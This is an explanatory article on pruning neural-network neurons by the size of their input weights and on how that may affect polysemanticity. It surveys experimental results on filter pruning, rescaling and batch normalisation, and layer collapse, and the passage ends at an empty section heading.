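# Pruning neurons by the size of their input weights, and what it does to the features the remaining neurons encode

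## Neurons, features and pruning

Pruning is the removal of parts of a neural network to make it smaller and reduce the compute needed to run it. It works because large networks usually have more parts than their task requires. Research on pruning goes back to 1988, and *A Survey on Deep Neural Network Pruning* (Cheng, Zhang and Shi, 2023) counts more than three thousand papers from 2020 to 2024 in its updated edition. One of the simplest methods is to delete whole neurons, starting with those whose incoming weights have the smallest average size (their magnitude score), and then retrain the remaining network.

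Engineers mostly ask how much pruning reduces a network's accuracy. Interpretability researchers, who try to work out what happens inside a network, worry about how pruning affects the neurons that remain. Some neurons respond to one recognisable thing, while others respond to several unrelated things and are much harder to interpret. Deleting neurons might make the remaining ones either more or less mixed in what they respond to.

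### What a neuron computes

A neural network is a stack of layers, and each layer is a set of neurons. A neuron takes a list of numbers x, either the raw input or the results of the previous layer, and turns it into a single number:

h = ReLU(w·x + b)

The list w holds the neuron's input weights, one for each incoming number in x. The product w·x multiplies each incoming number by its weight and adds up the results. The bias b shifts the sum up or down, and ReLU (rectified linear unit) replaces any negative result with zero, which gives the neuron's activation h. If w = (2, −1) and b = −0.5, the input (1, 0.5) gives 2 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 1, so the activation is 1. The input (0, 1) gives −1.5, which ReLU turns into 0.

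Each neuron in the next layer multiplies h by its own weight, and these weights are the first neuron's output weights. A neuron's input weights determine what it responds to, and its output weights determine how that response affects the rest of the network. Training adjusts all the weights and biases until the network's outputs on example data are good enough.

The input weights of a layer form a matrix with one row per neuron, and each neuron's output weights form one column of the next layer's matrix. The same is true of the transformer, the type of network behind current language models. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives one of the transformer's standard blocks as W₂ σ(W₁x + b₁) + b₂, where σ is the activation function, the rows of W₁ are input weights and the columns of W₂ are output weights. In image networks, the counterpart of a neuron is a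 convolutional filter, a small grid of weights that slides across the picture.

### Features and mixed neurons

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents and uses, such as the colour red or the presence of a dog's snout. This definition is loose. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three versions: any function of the input, any property a human can understand, and any property that a large enough network would reliably represent with its own neuron. They used the third, which they admit is slightly circular. Experiments on artificial data largely avoid the problem because the researchers choose the features themselves.

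A monosemantic neuron responds to one feature, and a polysemantic, or mixed, neuron responds to several unrelated ones. Plettscher gives an example with coloured shapes in *Influence of Pruning on Polysemanticity in Artificial Neural Networks*, a bachelor's thesis from the University of Hagen. If one neuron fires for squares and another for red, both are monosemantic, and a red square makes both fire. If instead one neuron fires for either triangles or anything red, and the other for either squares or anything red, the two neurons cover three features instead of two. But when both fire, the picture may contain something red, or a triangle and a square of some other colour, and we can't tell which from the two activations alone.

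In real networks the combinations can be odder. Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, use the example of a neuron that responds to images of both cats and cars. To count a neuron as mixed, Barez and colleagues also require that intervening on its activation affect the network's behaviour towards both concepts. Mixed neurons are common by either test, and Elhage and colleagues remark that unmixed ones seem to be rare in large language models.

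The most discussed explanation is superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. (A feature's direction is the pattern of activations it produces across the layer.) Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, work through the smallest case, in which a single number stores two features. The first feature is stored as +1 and the second as −1, so a positive number means that the first is present and a negative number means that the second is. The code fails only when both occur together and cancel to zero. If each feature occurs independently in 5% of inputs, both occur in 0.25% of them, whereas a network that stored only the first feature would miss the second in 5%. Rare features can therefore share space with few errors. Elhage and colleagues found that small networks learn to do this when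 trained to store five features of unequal importance in two dimensions. When the features were present most of the time, the network stored the two most important ones without overlap and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, and at 90% it stored all five, arranged like the corners of a pentagon.

Superposition produces mixed neurons, but neurons can also be mixed without it. Shi and colleagues give the example of two features whose directions are at right angles to each other but rotated 45 degrees from the neurons. Each neuron then responds to both features, even though there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own. Because ReLU acts on each neuron separately, training has some tendency to align features with neurons, but this is not guaranteed. Bereska and Gavves list noise during training as another possible cause of mixing,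 since it can favour spreading one feature over several neurons as a backup. These other causes make it less certain that deleting neurons from an already full layer will increase mixing, which would be almost unavoidable if a shortage of neurons were the only cause.

### Removing neurons and removing weights

Two quite different operations go by the name of pruning. Neuron pruning (also called structured pruning) removes whole neurons. Weight pruning (also called unstructured pruning) sets single weights to zero and leaves every neuron in place. Here is a made-up layer with three neurons and four inputs, so that each line is one row of the weight matrix:

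| Neuron | Trained input weights | After neuron pruning | After weight pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9, −0.7, 0.1, 0.7 | 0.9, −0.7, 0.1, 0.7 | 0.9, −0.7, **0**, 0.7 |
| B | 0.2, 0.1, −0.3, 0.4 | deleted | **0**, **0**, −0.3, 0.4 |
| C | −0.6, 0.05, 1.1, 0.45 | −0.6, 0.05, 1.1, 0.45 | −0.6, **0**, 1.1, 0.45 |

The average size of the input weights is 0.6 for A, 0.25 for B and 0.55 for C, so the magnitude rule deletes B. Weight pruning removes the four smallest entries, wherever they are in the matrix. Both operations remove four of the twelve numbers, so the pruning ratio is one third for each when counted in parameters of this matrix, but when counted in neurons it is one third for neuron pruning and zero for weight pruning. A reported figure of "33% pruned" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which count it uses.

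Neuron pruning also deletes B's bias and output weights, so the next layer's matrix loses a column. The result is an ordinary, smaller network that runs faster on any computer. Cheng and colleagues explain that the scattered zeros left by weight pruning save time only with special hardware or software. In small and medium networks, researchers usually implement weight pruning with a mask, a grid of ones and zeros that multiplies the weights and keeps the deleted ones at zero during later training.

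Weight pruning and neuron pruning also differ in how they affect mixing. Weight pruning can cut the connection through which a second feature reached a neuron, so the neuron immediately stops responding to that feature, and no neurons are removed. Neuron pruning within a layer leaves A and C exactly as they were, so any change in what they respond to has to come from retraining or from pruning in an earlier layer. Most of the published evidence comes from weight pruning, so it is only indirect evidence about removing whole neurons.

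### The pruning cycle

The usual procedure is to train a large network to completion, rank its neurons or weights with a scoring rule, remove the lowest-ranked ones, and train further to repair the damage. The ranking can be local, within each layer, or global, across all layers at once. *Rethinking the Value of Network Pruning* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2018) stresses that a local ranking with a fixed percentage per layer sets the shape of the final network before any neuron is scored, while under a global ranking the scores determine each layer's width.

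Researchers can prune a network all at once or in small steps, retraining after each step. In their iterative experiments, Renda, Frankle and Carbin (2020), in *Comparing Rewinding and Fine-tuning in Neural Network Pruning*, removed 20% of the remaining weights per round, which leaves about 11% after ten rounds. Small steps usually allow more pruning at the same accuracy, but each one requires more training.

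Of the three ways to retrain a pruned network, fine-tuning is the standard one. It continues training from the surviving weights with a small learning rate (the size of the adjustments that training makes), often the last one used in the original training. Renda and colleagues found that keeping the surviving weights but returning to the larger learning rates from earlier in training worked better than fine-tuning across the image and translation networks they tried.

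The second way is rewinding, which resets the surviving weights to their values at or near the start of training. Frankle and Carbin (2018) introduced it in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* to test whether a large network contains a small one that could have learned the task alone, given its favourable starting values. In a small network for recognising handwritten digits, they kept 21% of the weights. With those weights reset to their original starting values, the network reached its lowest validation loss 2.51 times faster than with new random values for the same connections, and its accuracy was half a percentage point higher. The experiment pruned individual weights and did not explicitly remove any neurons.

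The third way keeps only the shape of the pruned network and trains it from scratch with new random weights. Liu and colleagues compared this with fine-tuning the surviving weights after removing the filters with the smallest weights. For one pruned version of ResNet-56, an image classifier, fine-tuning reached 92.67% accuracy on the CIFAR-10 image set. Training from scratch reached 93.05% when it used as much computation as training the original large network. They concluded that the inherited weights are typically of little use. *Dynamical Isometry* (2021) reports that, for the same kind of filter pruning, fine-tuning does better than training from scratch when it uses a better learning-rate schedule. The disagreement is at least partly about learning rates, and it remains unclear whether the surviving weights are useful.

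The choice between fine-tuning a pruned network and training it from scratch also limits what an experiment on mixing can show. During fine-tuning, the surviving neurons' features develop from those in the original network. Training from scratch keeps only the layer widths, so any mixing that appears is unrelated to what the surviving neurons used to encode.

### More mixing or less?

Suppose the 100 neurons in a layer each represent a different feature, and pruning removes 50 of the neurons. What do the remaining 50 respond to after retraining?

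One possibility is that features share neurons. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) uses the pigeonhole principle to argue that when there are more features than neurons, each feature cannot have its own neuron. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022) reaches a similar conclusion using feature capacity, the fraction of a dimension dedicated to a feature. If fifty neurons encode a hundred features, each neuron encodes at least two on average. Plettscher therefore expected mixing to rise when he began his experiments.

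But the arithmetic holds only if all hundred features are still there. Deleting a neuron also deletes its representation, and retraining tends to rebuild a feature only if doing so improves the network's answers by more than the added interference worsens them. Retraining may therefore leave some features out. When Elhage and colleagues trained networks on five features that were present most of the time, the networks dropped three and represented the other two without mixing them. If the neurons with the smallest weights carry the weakest features, pruning could leave fifty features on fifty neurons, with no more mixing than before. If the deleted neurons were the ones that mixed features most, average mixing would even fall.

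Pruning a neuron does not always remove the features it helps encode. *On the creation of narrow AI* (2025) describes attempts to prune small networks so that they keep one subtask and lose another. The subtasks were often entangled in the same parts of the network. After heavier pruning, another 1,000 steps of training restored performance on the wanted subtask, but the unwanted one was not always completely removed. How entangled the two were depended strongly on the random seed, so a result from a single trained network is weak evidence.

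Early findings on real networks were mixed. *Toward Transparent AI* (Räuker, Ho and colleagues, 2022) cites one compressed network whose remaining neurons were more interpretable than before, and another set of experiments in which pruning did not make neurons more interpretable.

Some of the disagreement may arise because researchers measure mixing in different ways. For the two rotated features, a measure based on single neurons shows thorough mixing, while a measure based on the overlap between features shows none. The terminology also varies. *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (2025) calls a model "more monosemantic" when it shows less superposition, whether or not its individual neurons have become less mixed. A pruned network can therefore be more mixed on one measure and less mixed on another, with both results correct.

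## Why neurons with small input weights are removed first

A neuron's magnitude score is the mean absolute value of its input weights:

s = (1/n) Σ|w_i|

Here n is the number of input weights and w_1 to w_n are the weights. Signs don't matter, so a weight of −0.6 counts as much as one of 0.6. The table shows each neuron's score in a made-up layer of four neurons with three inputs each. Pruning half of the neurons removes the third and fourth.

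| Neuron | Input weights | Score s | Range of w·x if every input lies between 0 and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9, −0.6, 0.3 | 0.6 | −0.6 to 1.2 |
| 2 | 0.5, 0.5, −0.2 | 0.4 | −0.2 to 1.0 |
| 3 | 0.1, −0.2, 0.3 | 0.2 | −0.2 to 0.4 |
| 4 | 0.05, 0, −0.1 | 0.05 | −0.1 to 0.05 |

The last column gives the reason for the rule. Over all possible inputs, the weighted sum of neuron 4 moves by at most 0.15, while that of neuron 1 can move by 1.8. The same holds for inputs of any size. Each product w_i·x_i is no larger than |w_i| times the largest input, and adding up the products gives

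|w·x| ≤ Σ|w_i||x_i| ≤ n·s·max|x_i|

The activation of a neuron with a small score can therefore vary only a little with its input. The activation may still be large, because the score leaves out the bias. Suppose neuron 4 has a bias of 1. Its activation then stays between 0.9 and 1.05 for any input, so it passes on very little information. If a neuron in the next layer multiplies that activation by 2, we can delete neuron 4 and add 2 to the next neuron's bias. This changes the next neuron's sum by at most 0.2.

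With a bias of −0.05 or lower, neuron 4 would never fire on these inputs, so deleting it would not change the output. In general, if the deleted neuron connects to the next one with weight v, adding v·ReLU(b) to the next neuron's bias limits the error to |v|·n·s·max|x_i|, because ReLU never enlarges a difference between two numbers. This limit also depends on the output weight and the size of the inputs, which the score ignores, so deleting a low-scoring neuron can still cause a large error if either is large.

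### The filter experiments

In *What is the State of Neural Network Pruning?*, Blalock, Gonzalez Ortiz and colleagues (2020) trace the removal of small weights to a 1989 paper by Janowsky and note that Han and colleagues reintroduced it in 2015. Both removed individual weights. The standard reference for removing whole filters is *Pruning Filters for Efficient ConvNets* by Li, Kadav and colleagues (2016), who wanted to make networks faster. In VGG-16, a widely used image classifier, the fully connected layers at the end hold 90% of the parameters but account for less than 1% of the arithmetic, so pruning them saves storage but hardly any time. Most of the arithmetic is in the convolutional layers, where deleting a filter shrinks both its own layer and the next.

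Li and colleagues scored each filter by the sum of its absolute weights. Within a layer, this gives the same ranking as the mean because every filter has the same number of weights. They deleted the lowest-scoring filters in each layer and copied the remaining weights into a smaller network. Their procedure does not move the constant part of a deleted filter's output into a bias, so retraining had to make up for the loss.

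The rule did not determine how many filters each layer lost, so they first pruned one layer at a time and measured the accuracy, then pruned the sensitive layers lightly or not at all. Layers whose filters all had similar sums were the sensitive ones, which makes sense because no filter in such a layer stands out as dispensable.

Pruning several layers together raises another problem because deletions in one layer change the scores in the next. A next-layer neuron with weights (0.1, 0.1, 0.9, 0.9) on the four neurons in the table scores 0.5. Once neurons 3 and 4 are gone, its remaining weights average 0.1. Li and colleagues got higher accuracy when they left the weights attached to already deleted filters out of the scores, especially when they pruned heavily.

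On CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, they tested a version of VGG-16 and two ResNets, networks whose blocks add their input to their output. On ImageNet, a much larger set of photos in a thousand classes, they tested ResNet-34. They pruned all the chosen layers at once and retrained for a quarter as long as the original training. If they pruned several versions of a network, the table gives the one that saved the most arithmetic.

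| Network and images | Parameters removed | Arithmetic removed | Accuracy before pruning | Accuracy after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 64.0% | 34.2% | 93.25% | 93.40% |
| ResNet-56, CIFAR-10 | 13.7% | 27.6% | 93.04% | 93.06% |
| ResNet-110, CIFAR-10 | 32.4% | 38.6% | 93.53% | 93.30% |
| ResNet-34, ImageNet | 10.8% | 24.2% | 73.23% | 72.17% |

For VGG-16, they removed half of the filters in the first convolutional layer and in each of the last six, a total of 1,568 of 4,224 filters (37%). The apparent gain in accuracy means little because the figures are the best test accuracy reached at any point during retraining. Also, when Liu and colleagues later trained the same kind of network five times, the results had a standard deviation of 0.16 percentage points. The results suggest that pruning reduced accuracy very little on CIFAR-10 and by about one percentage point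 on ImageNet.

VGG-16 was also an easy case, because a network with many filters to spare will tolerate many ways of choosing which to remove. Each of its 512-filter layers could lose at least 60% of its filters without retraining before accuracy fell, and almost 90% with retraining. Li and colleagues suggest that this is because these filters work on maps of only 4×4 or 2×2 points, which may have no meaningful spatial pattern to detect.

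To check whether the choice of filters mattered, they pruned VGG-16 layer by layer in three orders: smallest filters first, random, and largest first. Removing the smallest first preserved accuracy better than random order in most layers, and in every layer when they removed 90% of the filters. Removing the largest first made accuracy fall quickly as the pruning ratio rose. They describe no retraining in this test, so it measures the immediate damage. This makes it better evidence for the rule than the accuracies after retraining, because retraining can make up for a bad choice.

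Li and colleagues also compared the rule with five statistics of the filters' outputs, which they computed by running all 50,000 training images through VGG-16. Four did worse than the sum of the weights at ranking filters for pruning. The fifth, based on how much a filter's output varies across the image, did as well or better up to a pruning ratio of about 60%, but its performance then dropped sharply, especially in the first three layers.

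### A cheap rule that does well

Computing the scores takes one pass over the weights. For this VGG-16, which has 15 million parameters, the additions amount to about a twentieth of the arithmetic needed to classify one picture. Scores based on activations need sample data and change with the sample. Other methods estimate how much removing a neuron would raise the network's error, which requires gradients (the rates at which the error changes with each weight). The oldest of these methods, such as Optimal Brain Damage from 1989, use second derivatives, which take even more computation. The magnitude rule needs only the trained weights and always gives the same ranking for the same network.

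Pruning by weight size is popular partly because it performs reasonably well. In their review of 81 pruning papers, Blalock and colleagues describe magnitude-based methods as common baselines that have proved competitive with more complex ones. They also found that many pruning methods beat random pruning when a large share of the network is removed, but not always when the share is small.

But a quarter of the papers that Blalock and colleagues reviewed compared their method with no other, and another quarter compared it with only one. For one common pairing of network and dataset, differences in how researchers removed small weights and fine-tuned the network changed the results nearly as much as switching to a different pruning method. Blalock and colleagues then pruned more than 800 networks under controlled conditions. Pruning by magnitude generally worked better than pruning by a gradient-based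 score, and random removal worked worst. All of these tests removed single weights, so they support using magnitude in general but provide little evidence about ranking whole neurons.

### Recovery without the rule

Retraining can hide a poor choice of neurons. In *Recovering from Random Pruning*, Mittal, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2018) asked how much of a pruned network's final accuracy comes from the scoring rule. They pruned two ImageNet classifiers, VGG-16 and ResNet-50, from the last convolutional layer back to the first, with one epoch of fine-tuning (one pass through the training data) after each layer. They then fine-tuned the whole VGG-16 network for another 12 epochs on a tenth of the training images. They tried seven ways of choosing filters on VGG-16, including random choice, and then compared random choice with the magnitude rule on ResNet-50.

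| Network | Filters removed per pruned layer | Accuracy, random choice | Accuracy, smallest first |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 (69% unpruned) | 25% | 65.0% | 66.7% |
| | 50% | 56.9% | 59.3% |
| | 75% | 41.5% | 43.6% |
| | 50%, fine-tuned on all the data | 67.0% | 67.6% |
| ResNet-50 (74.5% unpruned), 32 layers pruned | 25% | 69.6% | 69.1% |
| | 50% | 63.7% | 63.3% |
| | 75% | 51.8% | 51.4% |

On VGG-16, the magnitude rule was the best of the seven rules at every pruning ratio, beating random choice by about two points. On ResNet-50, random choice was slightly ahead every time, including in a lighter version that pruned only 16 layers. Mittal and colleagues don't report how much results varied across repeated runs, so gaps of half a point could be due to chance.

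The two rows for VGG-16 at 50% are the most informative. Choosing filters by weight beat choosing them at random by 2.4 points when the final fine-tuning used a tenth of the data, but by only 0.6 points when it used all of it, so more retraining removed most of the advantage. Mittal and colleagues attribute the recovery from pruning to the network's plasticity, meaning that the remaining filters can adapt to the loss of almost any others.

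Mittal and colleagues also measured accuracy immediately after each layer lost its filters. Removing filters at random reduced accuracy no more than the other methods did, except in the first four layers, where removing the filters with the smallest weights reduced it less. This is hard to reconcile with the three-order test on VGG-16, in which removing the smallest first did better in most layers. The amount removed may explain part of the difference, since smallest-first removal had its clearest advantage in that test at 90%, and Mittal and colleagues stopped at 75%. The two tests also used different image sets.

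In another of their tests, the magnitude rule did better than random choice. They pruned VGG-16 for only 52 of the thousand ImageNet classes and fine-tuned it on those. With 75% of the filters removed, accuracy was 72.9% with the magnitude rule and 69.2% with random choice. The rule therefore seems to carry some information about which filters matter, at least in VGG-16, but it adds only a few points of accuracy, far less than retraining adds to a pruned network.

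Training the smaller network from scratch is a harsher test, since it keeps none of the chosen filters. Li and colleagues found that their pruned ResNet-56 reached 93.06% accuracy after retraining, while a network of the same shape trained from random weights reached only 91.31%. They suggested that small networks may be difficult to train.

Liu and colleagues compared fine-tuning with training from scratch on the same target shapes, and training from scratch did better. The small ResNet-56, trained from random weights for no more epochs than the large network, reached 92.54% accuracy, more than a point above Li and colleagues' figure. For the pruned VGG-16, fine-tuning gave 93.41% and training from scratch gave 93.62%, or 93.78% with as much computation as the original large network had used. On ImageNet, the more heavily pruned ResNet-34 reached 72.29% with fine-tuning and 72.91% from scratch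 with at most twice as many epochs. Liu and colleagues suspect that earlier from-scratch baselines looked weak because they used less careful settings, weaker data augmentation (training on altered copies of the images) and too little computation.

A better learning rate might have helped their fine-tuned networks, but the accuracy of a network trained from random weights doesn't depend on which filters the rule selected. If that network matches the pruned one, the pruned network's accuracy is weak evidence that the rule removed the right filters. It's even weaker evidence that the deleted filters encoded nothing useful, since the remaining filters may have taken over their function during retraining.

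### Where the rule stands now

Despite all this, the rule is still in use. *SPRUNN* (2026), which proposes a rule based on the similarity between filters, lists weight magnitude and similarity as the two most popular criteria. *Tiny Titans* (2025), a tutorial on pruning by Tavares, Mugnaini and colleagues, calls magnitude a prevalent technique and credits Li and colleagues with the first successful structured pruning. It also lists the technique's weaknesses, including that the scores within a network often differ too little to separate important parts from unimportant ones. According to *Loss-Aware Automatic Selection of Structured Pruning Criteria for Deep Neural Network Acceleration* (2025), researchers have no widely accepted rule for ranking filters. The method it proposes automatically picks among several simple scores, two of which measure weight size.

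The broadest comparison is PruningBench, a benchmark that Li, Li and colleagues (2024) present in *A Comprehensive Study of Structural Pruning for Vision Models*. They produced 645 pruned networks from five architectures, including two ResNets, a VGG network and a vision transformer, with the same fine-tuning for every scoring rule. None of the twelve rules ranked first in every comparison. The two that use weight size alone (one adds up the absolute weights, the other their squares) were typically the most reliable and placed in the top five in most rankings. Their rank improved slightly as the pruning got heavier. Random removal, also one of the twelve, isn't among the six rules that the team singles out as strong.

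That looks like a better result for the rule than Mittal and colleagues found, but the two experiments set layer widths differently. Mittal and colleagues removed the same share from every pruned layer, so both methods produced networks of the same shape and only the choice of filters differed. PruningBench ranks globally, keeping at least 10% of each group of connected layers, so the scores also determine how wide each layer ends up. Good widths alone can help a lot. In one of Liu and colleagues' experiments on a VGG network, all the networks were trained from random weights. Those with layer widths found by a global ranking of learned scaling factors, rather than weight sizes, matched the accuracy of those with uniformly pruned widths while using a fifth of the parameters. Some of the magnitude rule's success in the benchmark may therefore come from how much it prunes each layer, with less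 depending on which neurons it removes there.

Researchers also haven't settled when random pruning is good enough. Tavares and colleagues write that it can match sophisticated criteria at high compression rates, nearly the opposite of what Blalock and colleagues concluded from the earlier literature. The two reviews may not contradict each other directly, because they draw on experiments that removed different things and used different amounts of retraining. For language models, *Exploring the Limits of Pruning* (2026) found that choosing neurons by their activations beat random removal in every model and at every pruning level tested, with two random draws as the control. That result is little evidence for or against ranking neurons by their input weights.

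Recent work on language models has largely moved away from using weight size as the only score. *Small LLMs* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compares six current pruning methods on the architecture of Llama-3.1-8B, an open model with eight billion parameters. Three of the six remove neurons or whole channels. One ranks them by the size of their activations, another multiplies weight size by the variance of the inputs, and the third learns during training what to remove. Multiplying by a measure of the inputs is a natural step because the bound above depends on the size of both the inputs and the weights.

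Xu and colleagues also updated the comparison with training from scratch. They trained the large model on 200 billion tokens (pieces of text about the size of a short word), removed about half of its parameters and retrained the rest on 50 billion tokens. With the method that ranks neurons by their activations, the pruned model averaged 66.3% on eight tests. A model of the same shape trained from random weights averaged 59.9% after the same 50 billion tokens and 67.5% after all 250 billion. With the other two neuron-removing methods, the pruned models still scored 0.6 and 1.4 points higher than models trained from scratch on 250 billion tokens. Inherited weights therefore help a lot when both models get the same short training, but little or not at all when the small model can train from scratch for as long as the whole pipeline did. The experiment didn't test removing neurons at random,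 so the advantage could come from keeping trained neurons of any kind.

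## When small input weights do not mean an unimportant neuron

A neuron can have a low magnitude score and still be important to the network, because the score doesn't include the neuron's output weights or the size of its inputs. The score also depends on how training happened to scale the neuron and on how many inputs its layer has.

### Rescaling a neuron

If we multiply a ReLU neuron's input weights and bias by a positive number c, its weighted sum grows by a factor of c. So does its activation, because ReLU only replaces negative values with zero. Dividing the output weights by c then cancels the change exactly:

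(v/c)·ReLU(c·w·x + c·b) = v·ReLU(w·x + b)

A neuron with input weights 0.1, −0.2 and 0.3 has a score of 0.2. Rescaling it with c = 10 changes the weights to 1, −2 and 3 and the score to 2.0, but the network still gives the same output for every input. If the other neurons in the layer score between 0.4 and 0.6, the magnitude rule deletes this neuron first with the original weights and last with the rescaled ones. By choosing a different c for each neuron, we could make the rule rank the neurons in a ReLU layer in any order.

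Nobody rescales a network like this before pruning it, so what matters is which of the equivalent versions training produces. Weight decay, a common addition to training that penalises the sum of all squared weights, favours one of them. Write |w| for the length of the list of input weights (the square root of the sum of their squares) and |v| for the length of the list of output weights. Leaving out the bias, the rescaled neuron adds this much to the penalty:

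c²|w|² + |v|²/c²

The derivative with respect to c is 2c|w|² − 2|v|²/c³, which is zero when c² = |v|/|w|. Both terms then equal |w||v|, so the penalty is smallest when the input and output weights have the same length. For example, a neuron with |w| = 0.5 and |v| = 8 contributes 64.25 to the penalty. With c = 4, both lengths become 2, and the contribution falls to 8.

In a network that has reached this balance, a neuron with small input weights also has small output weights. Ranking neurons by the length of their input weights then gives the same order as ranking them by the product |w||v|, which rescaling cannot change. This is probably part of why the magnitude rule works as well as it does.

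The magnitude score doesn't exactly match the length of a neuron's weight vector, because it averages the absolute weights. The weights (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) both have length 1, but their scores are 0.25 and 0.5. When two neurons have weight vectors of equal length, the rule therefore deletes the one that depends on fewer inputs first. If each input carried a single feature, that neuron would also mix fewer features.

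Training without weight decay doesn't create this balance, but it tends to preserve whatever balance there was at the start. Rescaling a neuron doesn't change the loss L (the error that training minimises). The slope of the loss in that direction is therefore zero, so w·∂L/∂w = v·∂L/∂v. Gradient descent moves each weight against its own slope, so |w|² and |v|² change at the same rate and their difference stays constant. Du, Hu and Lee (2018), in *Algorithmic Regularization in Learning Deep Homogeneous Models*, proved this for every hidden neuron in networks with ReLU or linear activations, assuming infinitely small training steps. The result holds only approximately with real step sizes, and it doesn't cover optimisers such as Adam, which adjust the step size separately for each weight.

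A network that starts with very small weights therefore stays close to balance as the weights grow. Otherwise, weight decay has to remove the difference gradually. At a learning rate of 0.1 and a weight decay of 0.0005, both common for image classifiers, the difference halves about every 7,000 steps, or 18 passes through CIFAR-10 in batches of 128.

### Filters followed by batch normalisation

In *Rethinking the Smaller-Norm-Less-Informative Assumption in Channel Pruning of Convolution Layers*, Ye, Lu and colleagues (2018) used the rescaling argument to question whether small weights mean little information. They added a second argument that applies to most modern image classifiers, including the ResNets in the filter experiments of Li, Kadav and colleagues. These networks use batch normalisation, which shifts and scales each filter's output to have mean 0 and variance 1, then multiplies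 it by a learned number γ and adds another, β. Multiplying all the weights of such a filter by ten has practically no effect, even if the output weights stay the same, because the normalisation divides the result by ten again.

This makes it harder to explain why filter norms carry any information in these networks. Rescaling a filter's weights doesn't change the loss, so infinitely small gradient steps would leave the norm at its random starting value. Differences in norm that reflect training must come from the finite size of real steps and from weight decay.

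Ye and colleagues proposed pruning by γ instead. Every γ multiplies an output with the same variance, so its size is easier to compare across filters and layers. They penalised the size of γ during training until some values reached zero. A filter whose γ is zero has a constant output, so they moved that constant into the next layer, deleted the filter and fine-tuned the network.

On CIFAR-10, this cut a four-layer network from 1.99 million parameters to 310,000 while accuracy rose from 89.0% to 89.5%. A ResNet-20 lost 37% of its parameters and about one percentage point of accuracy. On ImageNet, a ResNet-101 went from 44.7 million parameters to 17.3 million, and its error rate rose from 23.6% to 25.4%. But Ye and colleagues didn't prune the same networks by filter norm, so these results don't show how much accuracy networks lose when pruning relies on the usual assumption. They also acknowledged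 that their method has no strong theoretical guarantee.

### Layer width under a global ranking

A global ranking compares neurons from layers whose weights have different typical sizes. PyTorch, a widely used software library for neural networks, by default draws a fully connected layer's starting weights uniformly between −1/√n and 1/√n, where n is the number of inputs to each neuron. The average absolute weight is half of the upper limit, or 1/(2√n), and this is also the average starting score. In a network with 10 inputs, hidden layers of 128 and 32 neurons, and 2 outputs, the starting values are:

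| Layer | Neurons | Inputs per neuron | Largest possible weight | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First hidden | 128 | 10 | 0.316 | 0.158 |
| Second hidden | 32 | 128 | 0.088 | 0.044 |
| Output | 2 | 32 | 0.177 | 0.088 |

The scores vary little within a layer. Their standard deviation is about 0.029 in the first hidden layer and 0.002 in the second, so before training practically every neuron in the second layer ranks below every neuron in the first. The second layer has 32 of the 160 hidden neurons, so deleting the lowest-scoring 20% at this point would delete the whole layer. The output neurons would then have no inputs, the network would produce the same output for every input, and retraining could only change what that output is.

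Training changes the weights, so a trained network of this shape, like the one Plettscher pruned with a global ranking, won't necessarily lose its second layer. But even a balanced network would have some of the same problem. If each neuron's input weights in the first hidden layer have the same length as its output weights, then the weight matrices before and after that layer have the same sum of squares. The first matrix has 1,280 weights and the second has 4,096, so a typical weight in the second is smaller by a factor of √(4,096/1,280), or about 1.8. That is about half the factor of 3.6 at the start of training.

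Tanaka, Yamins and colleagues (2020), in *Pruning neural networks without any data by iteratively conserving synaptic flow*, trained the image classifier VGG-19 on CIFAR-10 and found that the average squared weight of each layer moved towards being inversely proportional to the number of weights in the layer. They also studied "layer collapse", in which pruning removes every weight in one layer while other layers still have weights to remove. When they pruned individual weights before any training, removing the smallest weights emptied the widest layers first, whereas removing weights at random emptied the smallest layer first.

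Pruning after training can also empty whole layers. In the weight-pruning experiments of *Considering Layerwise Importance in the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2023), ranking weights by magnitude caused layer collapse in every VGG and ResNet network tested. The VGG network's accuracy fell to chance, but the ResNets kept working because their empty layers were in the skip connections, which carry information around a block, so the main path was still open. For pruning whole channels, *One Shot vs. Iterative* (2025) sets a separate pruning ratio for each layer instead of using a global ranking, which can leave a layer with no channels.

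A local ranking can't empty a layer unless its pruning ratio is set that high, but badly chosen ratios can still do a lot of damage. In *Input-Layer Starvation*, Biswas (2026) removed 80% of the individual weights in every layer of a small convolutional network that sorts internet traffic into 34 types. The first layer had 192 weights, three for each of its 64 filters, and kept 38. That left 46% of the filters with no input. After fine-tuning, macro-F1, an accuracy measure that counts every class equally, averaged 0.271 over five trained networks, down from 0.542.

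Pruning the same total share with a global ranking reduced macro-F1 by only about 0.013, and leaving the first layer unpruned gave a similar loss. The width effect helped the global ranking, because PyTorch's default initialisation makes weights in a layer with three inputs per filter about eight times as large as those in the next layer, which has 192 inputs per filter. Biswas also repaired some of the damage from the original pruning by recomputing the averages used for batch normalisation, which reduced the loss in macro-F1 to 0.039 without changing any weights.

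Another remedy is to divide each score by the average for its layer before ranking all the neurons together. *Optimal Brain Apoptosis* (2025) normalises scores this way when it tests how well they match the true importance of neurons across a ResNet-32. Dividing by the average doesn't make layers fully comparable, though. In the untrained example network, the normalised scores would have a standard deviation of 18% in the first hidden layer and only 5% in the second, because scores in the second layer average over more weights. The lowest-ranked 20% would then come almost entirely from the first layer.

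A simpler safeguard is to cap the share of any layer that can be pruned, such as the 90% limit in PruningBench. Pruning in small steps with training in between also helps. Tanaka and colleagues found that this avoided layer collapse in magnitude pruning if there were enough rounds. They suggest that training raises the relative scores of weights in the layers that have lost the most. This fits the balance argument, since a layer with fewer weights but the same sum of squares must have larger weights on average.

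Uneven layer widths also affect how much neurons mix features. A network that loses 20% of the neurons in every layer can have the same pruning ratio as one that loses nearly all of a single layer. Without skip connections, the few neurons left in that layer have to carry all the information the output depends on. The overall ratio alone therefore doesn't show how crowded each layer became.

### Output weights and activity

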